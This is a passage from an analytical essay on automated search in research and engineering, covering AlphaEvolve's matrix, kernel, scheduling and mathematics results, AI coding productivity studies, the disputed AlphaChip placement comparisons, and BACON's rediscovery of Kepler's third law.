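The 12% figure also leaves out additions. Strassen's method takes 18 additions and subtractions at each level, or 198 over two levels. The 2026 version of the new method by Dumas and colleagues, designed to reduce rounding errors, takes 284 additions, doublings and halvings. If a program splits the 4,096-wide matrices all the way down to single numbers, the new method takes about 121 billion operations in total and Strassen's takes about 97 billion. The new method is then about 25% slower, if every operation takes the same time. Some variants of both methods need fewer additions, but Strassen's remains faster at this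 size with those too.

A sensible program would stop splitting earlier. If it stops at blocks 64 numbers wide and multiplies those in the ordinary way, the new method needs about 4% fewer operations in total than Strassen's, rather than 12% fewer. The 4% figure doesn't include the time needed to move the numbers around in memory.

### What a faster kernel does for a training run

Novikov and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve to speed up the training of Gemini, the language model that AlphaEvolve runs on. They used it to improve a kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on a specialized chip. This kernel multiplies large matrices by cutting them into tiles, and good tile sizes depend on the shapes of the matrices and on details of the chip's memory. AlphaEvolve evolved the rule for choosing tile sizes without changing the mathematics, so the speedup is unrelated to the 48-multiplication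 method.

The researchers collected matrix shapes from people who used the kernel. They gave half of the shapes to the evaluator, which timed each candidate rule on real chips, and kept the other half for a final test. The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the expert-designed rule did, and it cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

These two numbers are enough to estimate the kernel's original share of training time. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast takes 1/1.23, or 81.3%, of its old time, which saves 18.7%. If that saving is 1% of total training time, the kernel's original share was 1/18.7, or about 5%. (If "23% faster" means 23% less time, the share was about 4%.) By Amdahl's law, even an infinitely fast kernel would therefore save only about 5% of training time. The 1% is rounded, so the true share could be from about 3% to 8%, but even then, larger savings would have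 to come from other parts of the training run.

Even a 1% saving is worth having on an expensive run. The engineers' work also got faster. According to the white paper, tuning this kernel had taken several months of engineering, while the automated search took days. *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Google DeepMind's accompanying announcement, gives the earlier time as weeks. Going from three months to three days would be a 30-fold speedup, but only for one of the many tasks in building a model.

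AlphaEvolve made another kernel, which handles the attention step in language models, 32% faster. Its changes to the compiler-generated code could have introduced errors, so the researchers compared each version with the original on random inputs. Experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs.

### Recovering unused capacity in data centres

A useful discovery can take very little code, as the scheduling of Google's data centres shows. The scheduler must place each new job on a machine with enough free processor capacity and memory. If it chooses badly, a machine may run out of processor capacity while much of its memory is still free, and no new job can use that memory.

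AlphaEvolve found a formula that fits on a few lines. Let c be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and m the share of its free memory. The machine's score is

−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and the scheduler prefers the machine with the highest score. The last two terms are smallest when c and m are equal, so the formula favours machines where the job would use up both resources evenly.

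Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. One machine has 4 processors and 16 gigabytes free, so c and m are both 0.5 and the score is −3. Another has 4 processors and 64 gigabytes free, so c is still 0.5 but m is 0.125, and the score is −4.875. The job goes to the first machine because its score is higher, which leaves the second machine's free processors for a job that can use more of its memory.

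People reduced the scheduling problem to two quantities, built a simulator from records of past workloads, and supplied the existing formula as the starting point. They also limited the damage a bad formula could do by using it only to rank machines that the scheduler had already found able to run the job. A bad formula could waste capacity, but it couldn't send a job to a machine that was too small. After the new formula did better in simulation on recent workloads that AlphaEvolve had not seen, Google started using it everywhere. It recovers 0.7% of the company's computing resources on average, which is a lot of machines at Google's size but speeds up the whole by a factor of only about 1.007.

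### Mathematics problems and a year of use

Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. Most involved finding an object that scores as well as possible on an exact measure. AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer on about 75% of the problems and found a better one on about 20%. It started from simple or random answers, and Google DeepMind reports that most experiments took only hours to set up.

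In one of the improvements, AlphaEvolve arranged 593 equal spheres in 11 dimensions so that they all touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping, one more than the previous record. It also fit a set of hexagons into a larger hexagon with a side of 3.942, down from 4.000. In a problem that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed about overlapping sets of numbers, it lowered a bound from 0.380926 to 0.380924.

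The 20% applies to problems that the researchers chose because they suited the method, so it is not a success rate for mathematics in general. Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao, mathematicians outside the company, suggested many of the problems and advised on how to state them. For some of the 75%, the answer that AlphaEvolve matched is probably the best possible. Even so, AlphaEvolve made progress on about ten problems from several branches of mathematics with broadly the same method, which AlphaTensor could not have done.

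A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) gave an account of how people had used the system since. All of its figures come from the company or its partners and customers, including these:

| Use | Reported result |
| --- | --- |
| Rules for what a computer keeps in its fast memory | two days of search instead of months of work |
| Spanner, a Google database | 20% less extra data written to storage |
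| Storage space that software takes up | nearly 9% less |
| Correcting errors in DNA sequencing | 30% fewer errors in detecting genetic variants |
| A model that plans the flow of power in electricity grids | finds a workable plan in over 88% of cases, up from 14% |
| Training a large model at Klarna, a payments company | twice as fast |
| Machine-learning models of forces between atoms at Schrödinger, a software company | about 4 times as fast |
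| Route planning at FM Logistic | 10.4% better, saving over 15,000 km a year |

The list shows that the method works on many kinds of problem, but it is a poor guide to the typical gain because the company chose which successes to include and doesn't say how many attempts failed. The company also gives few details about what it compared the results with. If 10.4% of the distance at FM Logistic is a little over 15,000 km, the routes add up to only about 145,000 km a year, which must be a small part of a logistics company's business. A technical lead at Schrödinger describes screening molecules "in days rather than months", but a fourfold speedup only turns four months into one, so he may have had an older method in mind.

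Klarna's gain was much larger than Gemini's 1%, probably because Google's engineers had already tuned Gemini's training code heavily, while Klarna's code had more room for improvement. The translation tool in the previous section is an extreme example of code with room for improvement, since reordering its loops removed nearly all the work. Automated search may therefore be worth more to ordinary companies than to the companies that build it. Outsiders can now test it more easily, because Google opened AlphaEvolve to selected customers in December 2025 and to customers generally in July 2026, according to *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025).

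### Speeding up training code

Anthropic uses a similar problem to test its models. It gives a model the code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, measures the time and tries again. *The Research Loop*, a commentary on Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, reports an average speedup of about 3 times for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and about 52 times for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

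This is very fast progress on a fixed task, far above the typical yearly rates in the previous section. But the 52-fold speedup depends on the code that Anthropic chose as a starting point. Part of it may come from removing waste that a careful engineer would never have left in, and the same model would speed up code like Gemini's far less. The result also doesn't mean that AI systems now train 52 times faster, because the code trains a small system and is only one part of the work.

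The task measures engineering much more directly than research, so *The Research Loop* seems too generous when it describes the task as involving original research. Making the code 52 times faster may well take original ideas, but Anthropic has fixed the goal, the code and the test in advance, so the model never has to choose what is worth speeding up. Anthropic divides the work of building a large model into engineering and research, and it counts writing code and running the infrastructure as engineering.

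### More code and few more releases

Most programming has no single number to improve, but some programming tasks come close to being well-defined. One is porting, which means rewriting a program in another programming language while keeping its behaviour the same. In July 2026, Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, was ported to Rust. Porting suits AI coding agents because the old program shows what the new one should do, and its existing tests can serve as an automatic evaluator. But the tests cover only the behaviour someone thought to check, so a port can pass them all and still fail for some users.

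For software work in general, researchers have to count what developers produce. He and colleagues (July 2026) studied 802 developers and found that AI tool use was associated with 2.09 times as many pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code. This count measures how much developers propose, not how useful it is. A developer who splits one large change into two small ones doubles the count without doing more work.

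Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. MIT Sloan reported their results in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026).

Bottlenecks could explain much of this gap. Someone has to work out what users need before the code is written, and afterwards other people may have to review it, make it work with the rest of the program, test it and decide whether to release it. If writing code became 2.8 times as fast (an increase of 180%) and everything else took as long as before, Amdahl's law gives an overall speedup of 1.3 when writing code originally took about 36% of the time. That share is plausible, and with it even instant coding would make releases only about 1.6 times as frequent.

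The calculation is only an illustration, because 180% is the largest increase the researchers found, and counts of code and releases don't measure time. The gap could also have other explanations. Developers may use AI for changes that weren't worth making before, which would add a lot of code but little that users notice. They may also put more changes into each release, in which case the number of releases understates the gain. A port is an extreme example, since it can involve rewriting a whole program and lead to a single release that looks the same to users. Some of the releases may also not have happened yet.

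These explanations imply different limits on the speedup. If review is the bottleneck, unreviewed pull requests should pile up, and AI that reviews code reliably would lead to many more releases. If most of the additional code has little value, better review would hardly help, because developers would still lack good ideas about what to build. The download figures fit the second explanation somewhat better, since faster review would produce more software but not more people who want it. But downloads are also an imperfect measure, because an update can improve a program for existing users without attracting new ones.

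## Automated chip design

Chip designers, unlike software developers, can't fix a mistake in their product once it has been made, so they check a design heavily in advance and have used automatic evaluators for decades. Chip design therefore looks like a good place for automated search, but any new method has to compete with a lot of existing software.

### From specification to fabrication

Designing a new chip often takes years, as Novikov and colleagues note. The work goes through roughly the following stages, though engineers often have to return to an earlier one:

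| Stage | What it produces | How people judge the result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specification | What the chip should do, and limits on its price, size and power | Judgement about customers and future software |
| Architecture | The main parts of the chip and how data moves between them | Simulators estimate speed on sample programs, but people choose the programs and the options |
| Circuit code | An exact description of the circuit's behaviour, in a language such as Verilog | Automatic tests, most of which people write |
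| Logic synthesis | A netlist, which lists the logic gates, the memories and the connections between them | Automatic: software can prove that the gates match the code |
| Placement | A position for each component | Automatic estimates, until the wires are in |
| Routing | A path for each wire | Automatic: software checks the spacing, timing and power |
| Verification | Evidence that the design does what people intended | Each check is automatic, but people decide what to check |
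| Fabrication | A physical chip | Measurement |

Synthesis, placement and routing are the stages of chip design closest to being well-defined. Verification, which runs alongside the other stages, has the same weakness as the tests for a software port.

Since about the end of the 1980s, most chip engineers have written code and let a synthesis program choose the gates. Placement software is at least as old. Igor Markov's *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024) traces its history from simulated annealing, which led the field until the mid-1990s, to methods that repeatedly divide the circuit into loosely connected parts, and then to the mathematical optimizers of the 2000s.

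Simulated annealing is a form of heuristic search. It starts from any layout and makes random changes, such as swapping two components. It keeps changes that improve the score. It also keeps some that worsen it, because otherwise it would get stuck at a layout that no single swap can improve. It accepts fewer bad changes as the run goes on.

### How AlphaChip works

The best-known attempt to improve on this software came from Google. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021), in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, described a placement system that the company later named AlphaChip. A chip consists of dozens of blocks, and each block contains macros (large components, here memories) and a great many standard cells, which are small logic gates. AlphaChip places the macros of one block at a time:

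1. A neural network receives the netlist, the size and type of each component, the partial layout so far and the next macro to place.
2. It chooses a square for that macro on a grid laid over the block. Squares where the macro would not fit are ruled out.
3. It repeats this until every macro has a position.
4. A conventional program places the standard cells in clusters, roughly as if the wires between them were springs.
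5. The system computes a reward, and training adjusts the network to make choices that led to high rewards more likely.

The reward is zero for every step except the last, when it is

reward = −(wire length + 0.01 × congestion + 0.01 × density)

Congestion is high where too many wires need to pass through the same area, and density is high where components are packed too tightly. The wires have no paths yet, so the system estimates their length. The usual estimate is the width plus the height of the smallest rectangle that contains all the components a connection joins. For three components at (0, 0), (3, 1) and (2, 4), this gives 3 + 4 = 7.

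Mirhoseini and colleagues calculate that 1,000 clusters can be arranged on a grid of 1,000 squares in more than 10²⁵⁰⁰ ways, compared with about 10³⁶⁰ positions in Go. Because there are so many possible layouts, they wanted a system that learns from experience. They first pre-trained it for 48 hours on up to 20 other blocks, then gave it up to six hours on each new block.

"A graph placement methodology for fast chip design" claimed that AlphaChip took under six hours to produce layouts "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics". Human designers need months, according to the paper. A designer proposes a layout, waits up to 72 hours for commercial software to evaluate it, and then revises it or asks colleagues to change the circuit code.

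The published results cover five blocks of Google's AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). AlphaChip's layouts used about 4% less power in total than the human layouts, and one block accounts for about four-fifths of the saving. Each signal on a chip has to arrive before the next tick of the clock. The worst missed deadline was smaller with AlphaChip on all five blocks, but the total of all missed deadlines was larger on three of them. Most of these results seem comparable to those of the human layouts, and the claim of a breakthrough depends mainly on the time saved.

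### Disputed comparisons

Cheng, Kahng and colleagues tried to reproduce the method on public designs in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), and had to reconstruct parts that Google had not released. In their tests, simulated annealing and commercial software both did better than Google's code. Markov's critique, first posted as *The False Dawn* (2023), drew on this study and an unpublished one by a second team at Google.

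*Nature* added a note to the 2021 paper in September 2023 to warn readers that people had questioned its performance claims. A year later it removed the note and published an addendum by the original authors. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* also announced the release of a pre-trained model. Markov replied that the addendum resolved none of his major concerns. In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) answered both critics and said *Nature* had found entirely in their favour.

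Nearly everyone involved has a stake in the outcome. Goldie and colleagues built AlphaChip. Kahng helped write RePlAce, one of the programs AlphaChip reportedly beat. Goldie and colleagues point out that Markov works for Synopsys, which sells competing tools, and that his critique did not disclose that he co-wrote the unpublished Google study. Markov also alleged misconduct, which they reject, but the technical arguments are easier to assess.

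Markov thought the 2021 comparisons were too easy. Mirhoseini and colleagues did not say how skilled the human designers were or how long they had worked. They ran RePlAce on clusters of cells, although its developers meant it for individual cells, and they did not report final chip measurements for simulated annealing. Markov also doubted the method because it places macros one by one on a coarse grid, while annealing can move a macro after placing it. In the second Google team's tests on one public IBM design, the method produced wires 60% longer than RePlAce's.

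Goldie and colleagues replied that Cheng and colleagues had not tested the real method. They said Cheng's team had skipped the pre-training, which is like judging a Go program that has never seen a game. The team had also used a twentieth as many processes to collect experience, stopped training too early, and tested on 45- and 12-nanometre designs, while Google's were below 7. (These sizes name generations of manufacturing technology, and smaller is newer.) The first objection is serious, because on one public processor design AlphaChip needed 48 hours without pre-training to approach the results it could get in six hours with pre-training.

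Cheng and colleagues then repeated the work and reported the results in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which a peer-reviewed journal accepted in December 2025. They used Google's own pre-trained model, ten times as many collecting processes as before and twice the suggested amount of training, and they added 7-nanometre designs. They also improved the annealing program, which now runs 80 searches at once and, nine times during the run, replaces the rest with copies of the best eight.

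The new tests cover three open-source designs in three manufacturing technologies. Annealing gave shorter wires than the pre-trained AlphaChip in seven of the nine cases, though AlphaChip did better on the total of missed deadlines in at least five. Human experts beat AlphaChip in most respects in five of the six cases with the two larger designs. Results were mixed on the smallest design, where the human layout had longer wires than AlphaChip's in two of the three cases. A commercial placement program from Cadence produced the shortest wires in all but one case.

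On a version of Google's public test design with 532 macros, annealing produced wires 12% shorter than AlphaChip's and took 10 hours instead of 189. The design's size matters because the team that published AlphaChip in *Nature* had defended it partly by saying that Google used it on blocks with over 500 macros.

Later tests did not support an earlier criticism that AlphaChip's success depended partly on commercial software. Google had used rough starting positions from such software to group the standard cells into clusters before running AlphaChip. In 2023, Cheng and colleagues found that good starting positions made the wires up to 10% shorter. Goldie and colleagues objected that the comparison had started with every component in a single spot. In their own test on a TPU block, removing the starting positions made almost no difference. In the new tests by Cheng and colleagues, layouts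 made without the commercial positions were, if anything, slightly better.

### A score that people chose

AlphaChip's reward is a proxy for what designers want, since a layout's real timing and power are known only after routing. The quality of this proxy may matter more than which program optimizes it best. Cheng and colleagues made 30 good AlphaChip layouts of a 7-nanometre design and routed each one. They compared the layouts' ranking by reward with their ranking by each final measurement, using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings are the same and 0 if they are unrelated.

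| Final measurement | Correlation with the reward | Chance that the layout with the better reward is also better on this |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length of the actual wires | 0.40 | 70% |
| Power | 0.32 | 66% |
| Total of missed deadlines | 0.09 | 55% |
| Worst missed deadline | 0.05 | 53% |

(The last column is (1 + correlation) / 2, which assumes no ties.) For timing, choosing between two good layouts by their reward was hardly better than choosing at random. Goldie and colleagues had already replied to a similar finding in 2023. They said that weak correlations are normal in machine learning, and that the study had included only layouts with good scores. The second point applies here too, because the reward may still help tell good layouts from terrible ones. But a designer trying to improve on the current layout needs to compare good layouts with each other.

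The results for the 7-nanometre version of BlackParrot, a processor design with 220 macros, show what can go wrong. "Cost" is the reward with its sign reversed, so lower is better in every column.

| Layout by | Cost | Wire length | Worst missed deadline | Total of missed deadlines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.91 | 8.9 metres | 201 picoseconds | 1,449 nanoseconds |
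| Simulated annealing | 0.81 | 7.3 metres | 120 picoseconds | 425 nanoseconds |
| Human experts | 1.19 | 6.5 metres | 89 picoseconds | 357 nanoseconds |

The human experts' design scored worst but produced the best chip, presumably because they paid attention to things the score leaves out. This seems to favour human judgement. However, some of what the experts know must already be in software, because Cadence's program did even better than they did on wire length and the total of missed deadlines.

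*How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) lists several influences on the quality of a placement besides wire length, including power delivery and the space around each macro. It suggests learning the reward from layouts made by human experts instead of writing it by hand. If this works, experts could pass on some of their knowledge without having to put it into words, though people would still need to make good layouts first.

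### Hours against months

The comparison between six hours and months of human work also has problems. As Markov points out, the six hours exclude pre-training and cover only the macros. The months include many rounds of evaluation and changes to the circuit code, while six hours is the time for one layout. The experts who made layouts for Cheng and colleagues took less than 12 hours for each design.

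If an evaluation takes the full 72 hours, reducing the time for a layout from 12 hours to six shortens one round from 84 hours to 78. Larger savings would require fewer rounds. That is possible, and Google's blocks may be much harder than the public ones, but Mirhoseini and colleagues did not report how many rounds each method needed.

AlphaChip was also slow compared with other software. Cheng and colleagues estimated that the 45-nanometre version of BlackParrot took about 21,500 processor-hours with AlphaChip, 896 with annealing and fewer than three with Cadence's program, counting each graphics processor as ten ordinary ones. Their AlphaChip runs took at least 35 hours even for the smallest design, but their equipment was about 2.6 times slower than Google's recommended setup and most runs had twice the suggested training. Correcting for both gives about seven hours for the smallest design,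 which is roughly consistent with Google's figure of six.

Even if layout time really fell from months to hours, the effect on the whole project would be limited. Suppose a chip takes two years from specification to fabrication, and layout work holds it up for three of those months. By Amdahl's law, eliminating that delay entirely would make the project 1.14 times as fast.

### Results from inside Google

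Outsiders can't repeat the tests on the chips that AlphaChip was built for, so how well it performs on them remains unsettled. Goldie and colleagues report that Google has used 10, 15 and 25 AlphaChip layouts in three successive generations of TPU, and 7 in its Axion processors. They argue that Google would not accept inferior layouts in a multi-billion-dollar project just to support a research paper. Google's use of the layouts is good evidence that they were adequate, but weaker evidence that other software would have done worse.

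Google researchers also describe a blind trial from May 2020. Engineers ranked anonymous layouts of 20 TPU blocks by their final measurements, and a panel of seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial program by 13 to 4 and another by 15 to 1, with the remaining blocks tied. It also produced the best layout more often than human experts did. This is a better comparison than the one in *Nature*, but licensing agreements prevented Google from publishing the details, and commercial programs have had years to improve since.

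Communications of the ACM asked Google and DeepMind for benchmark results and did not get them. Goldie and colleagues similarly complain that Cheng and colleagues did not share some of the files needed to repeat the 2023 tests.

Both sides may be partly right. The released model learned from 20 TPU blocks, so it could do well on the next TPU and poorly on an open-source processor. Some evidence suggests that pre-training helps. On the 532-macro design, training from scratch failed, while the pre-trained model eventually found a good layout. But when Cheng and colleagues did their own pre-training on one large design, it worked with three or four variants of the design and failed with five or seven, so it isn't clear that outsiders can get the benefits of experience Google reports. Running the improved annealing program and a current commercial one on the same TPU blocks would settle much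 of the argument.

### AlphaEvolve's change to a circuit

Placement starts from a finished netlist. Google has also tried automated search at an earlier stage, using AlphaEvolve (the evolutionary coding agent described in the previous section) to rewrite circuit code. Novikov and colleagues gave it the Verilog code for an arithmetic circuit in the part of the TPU that multiplies matrices, aiming to reduce the circuit's area and power without changing what it does. Engineers had already optimized this code heavily.

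AlphaEvolve found a simple code rewrite that removed unnecessary bits from a TPU circuit. For example, the sum of two 8-bit numbers never needs more than 9 bits, so if the code reserves 16, seven of them are always zero, and the wires and gates that carry them do nothing. The TPU's designers confirmed that the new circuit was correct, and Google included the change in a forthcoming TPU.

Novikov and colleagues give no figure for the area or power saved. They also report that the synthesis software, which runs later in the process, independently found the same improvement. The finished chip may therefore be much the same as it would have been without AlphaEvolve, though cleaner code at an early stage can still help engineers. The team's shorter announcement doesn't mention that the synthesis software found the improvement too, so a reader could easily think the TPU would otherwise have kept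 the extra bits.

The example shows that circuit code can suit automated search. An engineer can check a rewrite against the original circuit, which is a much more reliable test than AlphaChip's reward. The gain was small, perhaps because people and older software had already found most savings of this kind.

### AI agents for circuit code and verification

More recent tools automate more of the design process. Cadence and Siemens, two of the main suppliers of design software, have announced AI agents for design and verification. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) cites these announcements along with new benchmarks for hardware bug repair and verification. *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (2025), a survey of autonomous chip design, lists systems that write circuit code, plan the use of other design tools, and generate assertions, which are statements that must always be true of a circuit (for example,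 that a buffer never overflows).

If AI could write assertions well, it would take over some of the work of deciding what to check. But if the same system writes the circuit and its checks and misreads the specification, both can contain the same mistake, and every test will pass.

Announcements and benchmarks don't show how good a finished chip would be. A fabricated chip is better evidence, but "designed by AI" can mean very different things. In the widely used TPUs with AlphaChip layouts, AI placed the macros of some blocks, while people and conventional software did nearly everything else. To judge a claim that AI designed a whole chip, one would want to know who wrote the specification and the tests, how often engineers stepped in, and whether someone outside the company had measured the chip against one that people designed for the same purpose in the same manufacturing technology.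 The manufacturing technology must match because a chip made with newer technology will usually be better even if its design isn't.

### Better design and better manufacturing

Tests by Cheng and colleagues allow a rough comparison of how much of the progress in chips comes from design, at least for placement, although they didn't run them for this purpose. They laid out the same three designs in 45-nanometre and 7-nanometre technology, which are about a decade apart. The table compares the human experts' layouts in the two technologies. The clock speeds are adjusted for the worst missed deadline, and the last column shows the difference in power between the best and worst placement methods at 7 nanometres.

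| Design | Logic area, 45 to 7 nm | Clock speed, 45 to 7 nm | Energy per clock tick, 45 to 7 nm | Effect of placement method on power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ariane | 15 times smaller | 1.4 times faster | 2.4 times less | 1% |
| BlackParrot | 16 times smaller | 1.5 times faster | 4.5 times less | 5% |
| MemPool | 14 times smaller | 2.1 times faster | 4.3 times less | 4% |

Placement matters more for speed. On BlackParrot, the best layout allowed a clock about 15% faster than the worst. That gain is valuable, but newer manufacturing made the same processor about 50% faster and shrank its logic to a sixteenth of the size. The manufacturing comparison uses open models of the two technologies, so the factors for real factories will differ, but probably not by enough to change the conclusion about placement.

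All these figures keep the architecture fixed, and changing it could bring larger gains. A TPU is fast largely because its designers devoted much of the chip to multiplying matrices, and rearranging the parts of a general-purpose processor would not have produced it. Mirhoseini and colleagues also expect changes in architecture to have an outsized effect on performance. They argue that architects could rarely explore large changes because judging each one took months of layout work, and that fast placement would remove this obstacle.

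The argument makes sense, but it doesn't depend much on AlphaChip, because Cadence's program could place BlackParrot's macros in about 20 minutes. Other steps, such as writing new circuit code and waiting for the final evaluation, are likely to take longer. AI that wrote reliable circuit code might therefore help architects more than AI that placed macros.

Better architectures also tend to use the additional transistors that manufacturing provides. Continuing to add transistors has taken a growing number of researchers, and much of their work requires experiments on physical equipment. If this progress slowed, designers would have to get more out of a roughly fixed number of transistors. Some ways of doing that, like removing unnecessary bits, work only once.

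## Historical discoveries reconstructed as computer search

AlphaEvolve and AlphaChip search for better answers to problems that people have posed. Herbert Simon doubted that a firm line separates well-defined problems from others, and he thought the same kind of search could explain how scientists discover laws of nature. *Scientific Discovery as Problem Solving* (Simon, Langley and Bradshaw, 1981) argues that discovery needs no special theory because it consists of the same steps as ordinary problem solving.

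Simon and colleagues admitted that science differs from other problem solving in some obvious ways. It can take many people many years, and its goals are often vague. The astronomers who found Neptune knew they were looking for an unseen planet that would explain oddities in other planets' orbits, but it is much harder to say what Darwin was looking for. However, people break a large, vague problem into smaller ones, and Simon and colleagues saw nothing special about the smaller problems in science.

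They compared revolutionary scientists to beginners. An expert recognizes a familiar type of problem and applies a method made for it. No such methods exist for new types of problems, so a scientist working on one has to try things out with general rules of thumb, as a novice does. These rules are also the easiest for programmers to give a computer.

If this is right, machines could in principle carry out every part of discovery. Simon and colleagues concluded that there was no reason to think any of it must stay "indefinitely beyond the powers of heuristic search". Their conclusion doesn't settle how long it would take to build such machines. Their main evidence was programs that rediscovered famous results.

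### BACON and Kepler's third law

The best known of these programs is BACON, named after Francis Bacon, who wanted science to start from observations. Its successes included rediscovering Johannes Kepler's third law, that the square of a planet's orbital period is proportional to the cube of its distance from the Sun. A planet four times as far away therefore takes eight times as long to go round.

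BACON starts with a table of numbers and applies a few rules:

- If a quantity has the same value in every row, report this as a law.
- If two quantities rise together, divide one by the other.
- If one rises as the other falls, multiply them.

It treats each new column in the same way as the original ones. The first version, BACON.1, worked on three imaginary planets:

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
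| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 9 | 27 | 0.333 | 3 | 1 |

D and P rise together, so the program divides D by P. The result, D/P, falls as D rises, so the program multiplies D/P by D and gets D²/P. This rises as D/P falls, so the program multiplies D²/P by D/P and gets D³/P², which is 1 for every planet.

The rules reach the law in three steps, but the search is easy even without them. If each of the two variables can have any whole-number power from −3 to 3, there are only 49 combinations, and a computer could try them all. Rules of thumb matter more when there are many variables. Later versions of BACON handled several variables and rediscovered the ideal gas law, Ohm's law and some of the main laws of nineteenth-century chemistry.

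### Heeffer's objections

Heeffer, in *Models of Scientific Discovery*, compared two of BACON's successes with the historical record, and began with the data. The BACON team admitted that the numbers for the three imaginary planets "were contrived to fit Kepler's law exactly". Heeffer points out that other formulas fit them too, such as

P = (11/60)D² + (17/12)D − 3/5

and argues that BACON missed this one because its rules were set up to find Kepler's law. This example is weaker than it looks. A quadratic has three adjustable numbers, so one can be made to fit any three planets at different distances. A fourth planet at D = 16 would separate the two formulas, since Kepler's law gives a period of 64 and the quadratic gives 69. But it is true that three invented planets are hardly a test.

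BACON.4 worked on a table of the six planets known to Kepler and found that D³/P² was 7.50 millionths for all of them, where D is a planet's distance from the Sun in multiples of the Earth's and P is its period in days. Simon and colleagues describe these as data that Kepler might have gathered, but somebody seems to have calculated most of the table from the law. For every planet except the Earth, the table's figures match 7.5 to within one part in 100,000, whereas Kepler's own distances from 1618, combined with the same periods, give 7.55 for Mercury and 7.42 for Saturn. The table's precision matters for the claim that BACON was in Kepler's position, but it probably matters little for what BACON could do, because a program that tolerated errors of a few percent would still find the law in Kepler's figures.

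A more damaging objection is that people supplied the relevant variables. BACON received two columns of data, both of which appear in the law. Kepler had worked on the astronomer Tycho Brahe's observations for seventeen years before he found the relation between the two variables. In that time he tried to explain the spacing of the planets with nested geometrical solids and with musical harmonies. He wrote that the third law came to him on 8 March 1618, that he rejected it after a calculation, and that he returned to it on 15 May. Arithmetic evidently accounted for little of the seventeen-year delay.

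The other case is the law of refraction, which describes how much light bends when it passes from one material into another. If one measures a ray's angle in each material from a line perpendicular to the surface, the ratio of the two sines is the same for every ray. BACON.4 received the sines instead of the angles, which gave it much of the answer. BACON.5 received the lengths of two sides of a triangle, whose ratio is again the sine.

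The data also can't have been historical, because one of the materials is a vacuum, and nobody could have done such experiments with one in the early seventeenth century. In the table as Heeffer reprints it, light bends the wrong way on entering water, and three of the sines are greater than 1, which is impossible.

Kepler used a table by the medieval scholar Witelo that was almost the same as one Ptolemy had made in the second century. For light passing from air into water, Ptolemy's table reads:

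| Angle in air | 10° | 20° | 30° | 40° | 50° | 60° | 70° | 80° |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Angle in water | 8° | 15.5° | 22.5° | 29° | 35° | 40.5° | 45.5° | 50° |

Each step is exactly half a degree smaller than the one before (7.5, 7, 6.5 and so on), so a simple formula fits the table perfectly. If i is the angle in air in tens of degrees, the angle in water is (33i − i²)/4. The true law fits less well, and at 80° it gives just under 48° instead of 50°. A program seeking the best fit to this table would have found the wrong law. Heeffer notes that an early version of BACON.5 could fit curves of this kind, and thinks it should have found this one.

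The table is so regular because someone, apparently Ptolemy or a later copyist, adjusted the values to change in steadily shrinking steps, as astronomers had long done in their own tables. Kepler noticed the pattern in Witelo's version and, because he knew something about how people make tables, concluded that Witelo had adjusted his measurements to put them in order. BACON was given only the numbers, without the background knowledge that would have cast doubt on them.

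Heeffer also argues that nobody found the law of refraction or Kepler's third law by looking for patterns in data. Kepler began his work on refraction with a diagram of light entering water and the idea that two lines in it must always have the same ratio. He tried at least eleven ratios and rejected every one, some by geometry and some by comparison with the table. The right pair of lines was in the same kind of diagram, but he missed it. Willebrord Snell and René Descartes read Kepler's book and later found the law. There is less evidence about the third law because Kepler didn't record how he came to it, so Heeffer goes too far in saying that data-driven induction "not at all fits" that discovery.

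### Possible replies

Heeffer's own account of refraction also relies on search. He wrote a program that generates Kepler's ratios along with many others. When he required both lines to start at the same point, only nine simple ratios were left, including the correct one. Heeffer accepts that discovery is problem solving and objects only to BACON's version of it, in which the laws come from the data. His evidence therefore gives some support to Simon's broader thesis. But Kepler's idea that some ratio must be constant was essential, and Heeffer put that into the program himself.

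The BACON team could also reply that later versions needed less help. According to *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3* (Langley, 1979), that version could identify and ignore irrelevant variables. The planetary distances it used were also close to Kepler's. It received each planet's angle around the Sun at different times instead of the planet's period. It found that the angle grew at a steady rate, made this rate (s, in degrees per day) a new variable, and found that D³s² was about 0.97 for every planet. Since the period is 360/s, this is Kepler's third law.

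This is a better test, but the data still contain a good deal of theory. Heeffer found no table of such data in Kepler's book. Nobody on Earth can directly measure an angle at the Sun, so an astronomer has to calculate it from a theory in which the planets go round the Sun. The input therefore already included Copernicus's discovery. The steady rate is also only an average, because planets move faster when they are nearer the Sun, as Kepler had shown in 1609.

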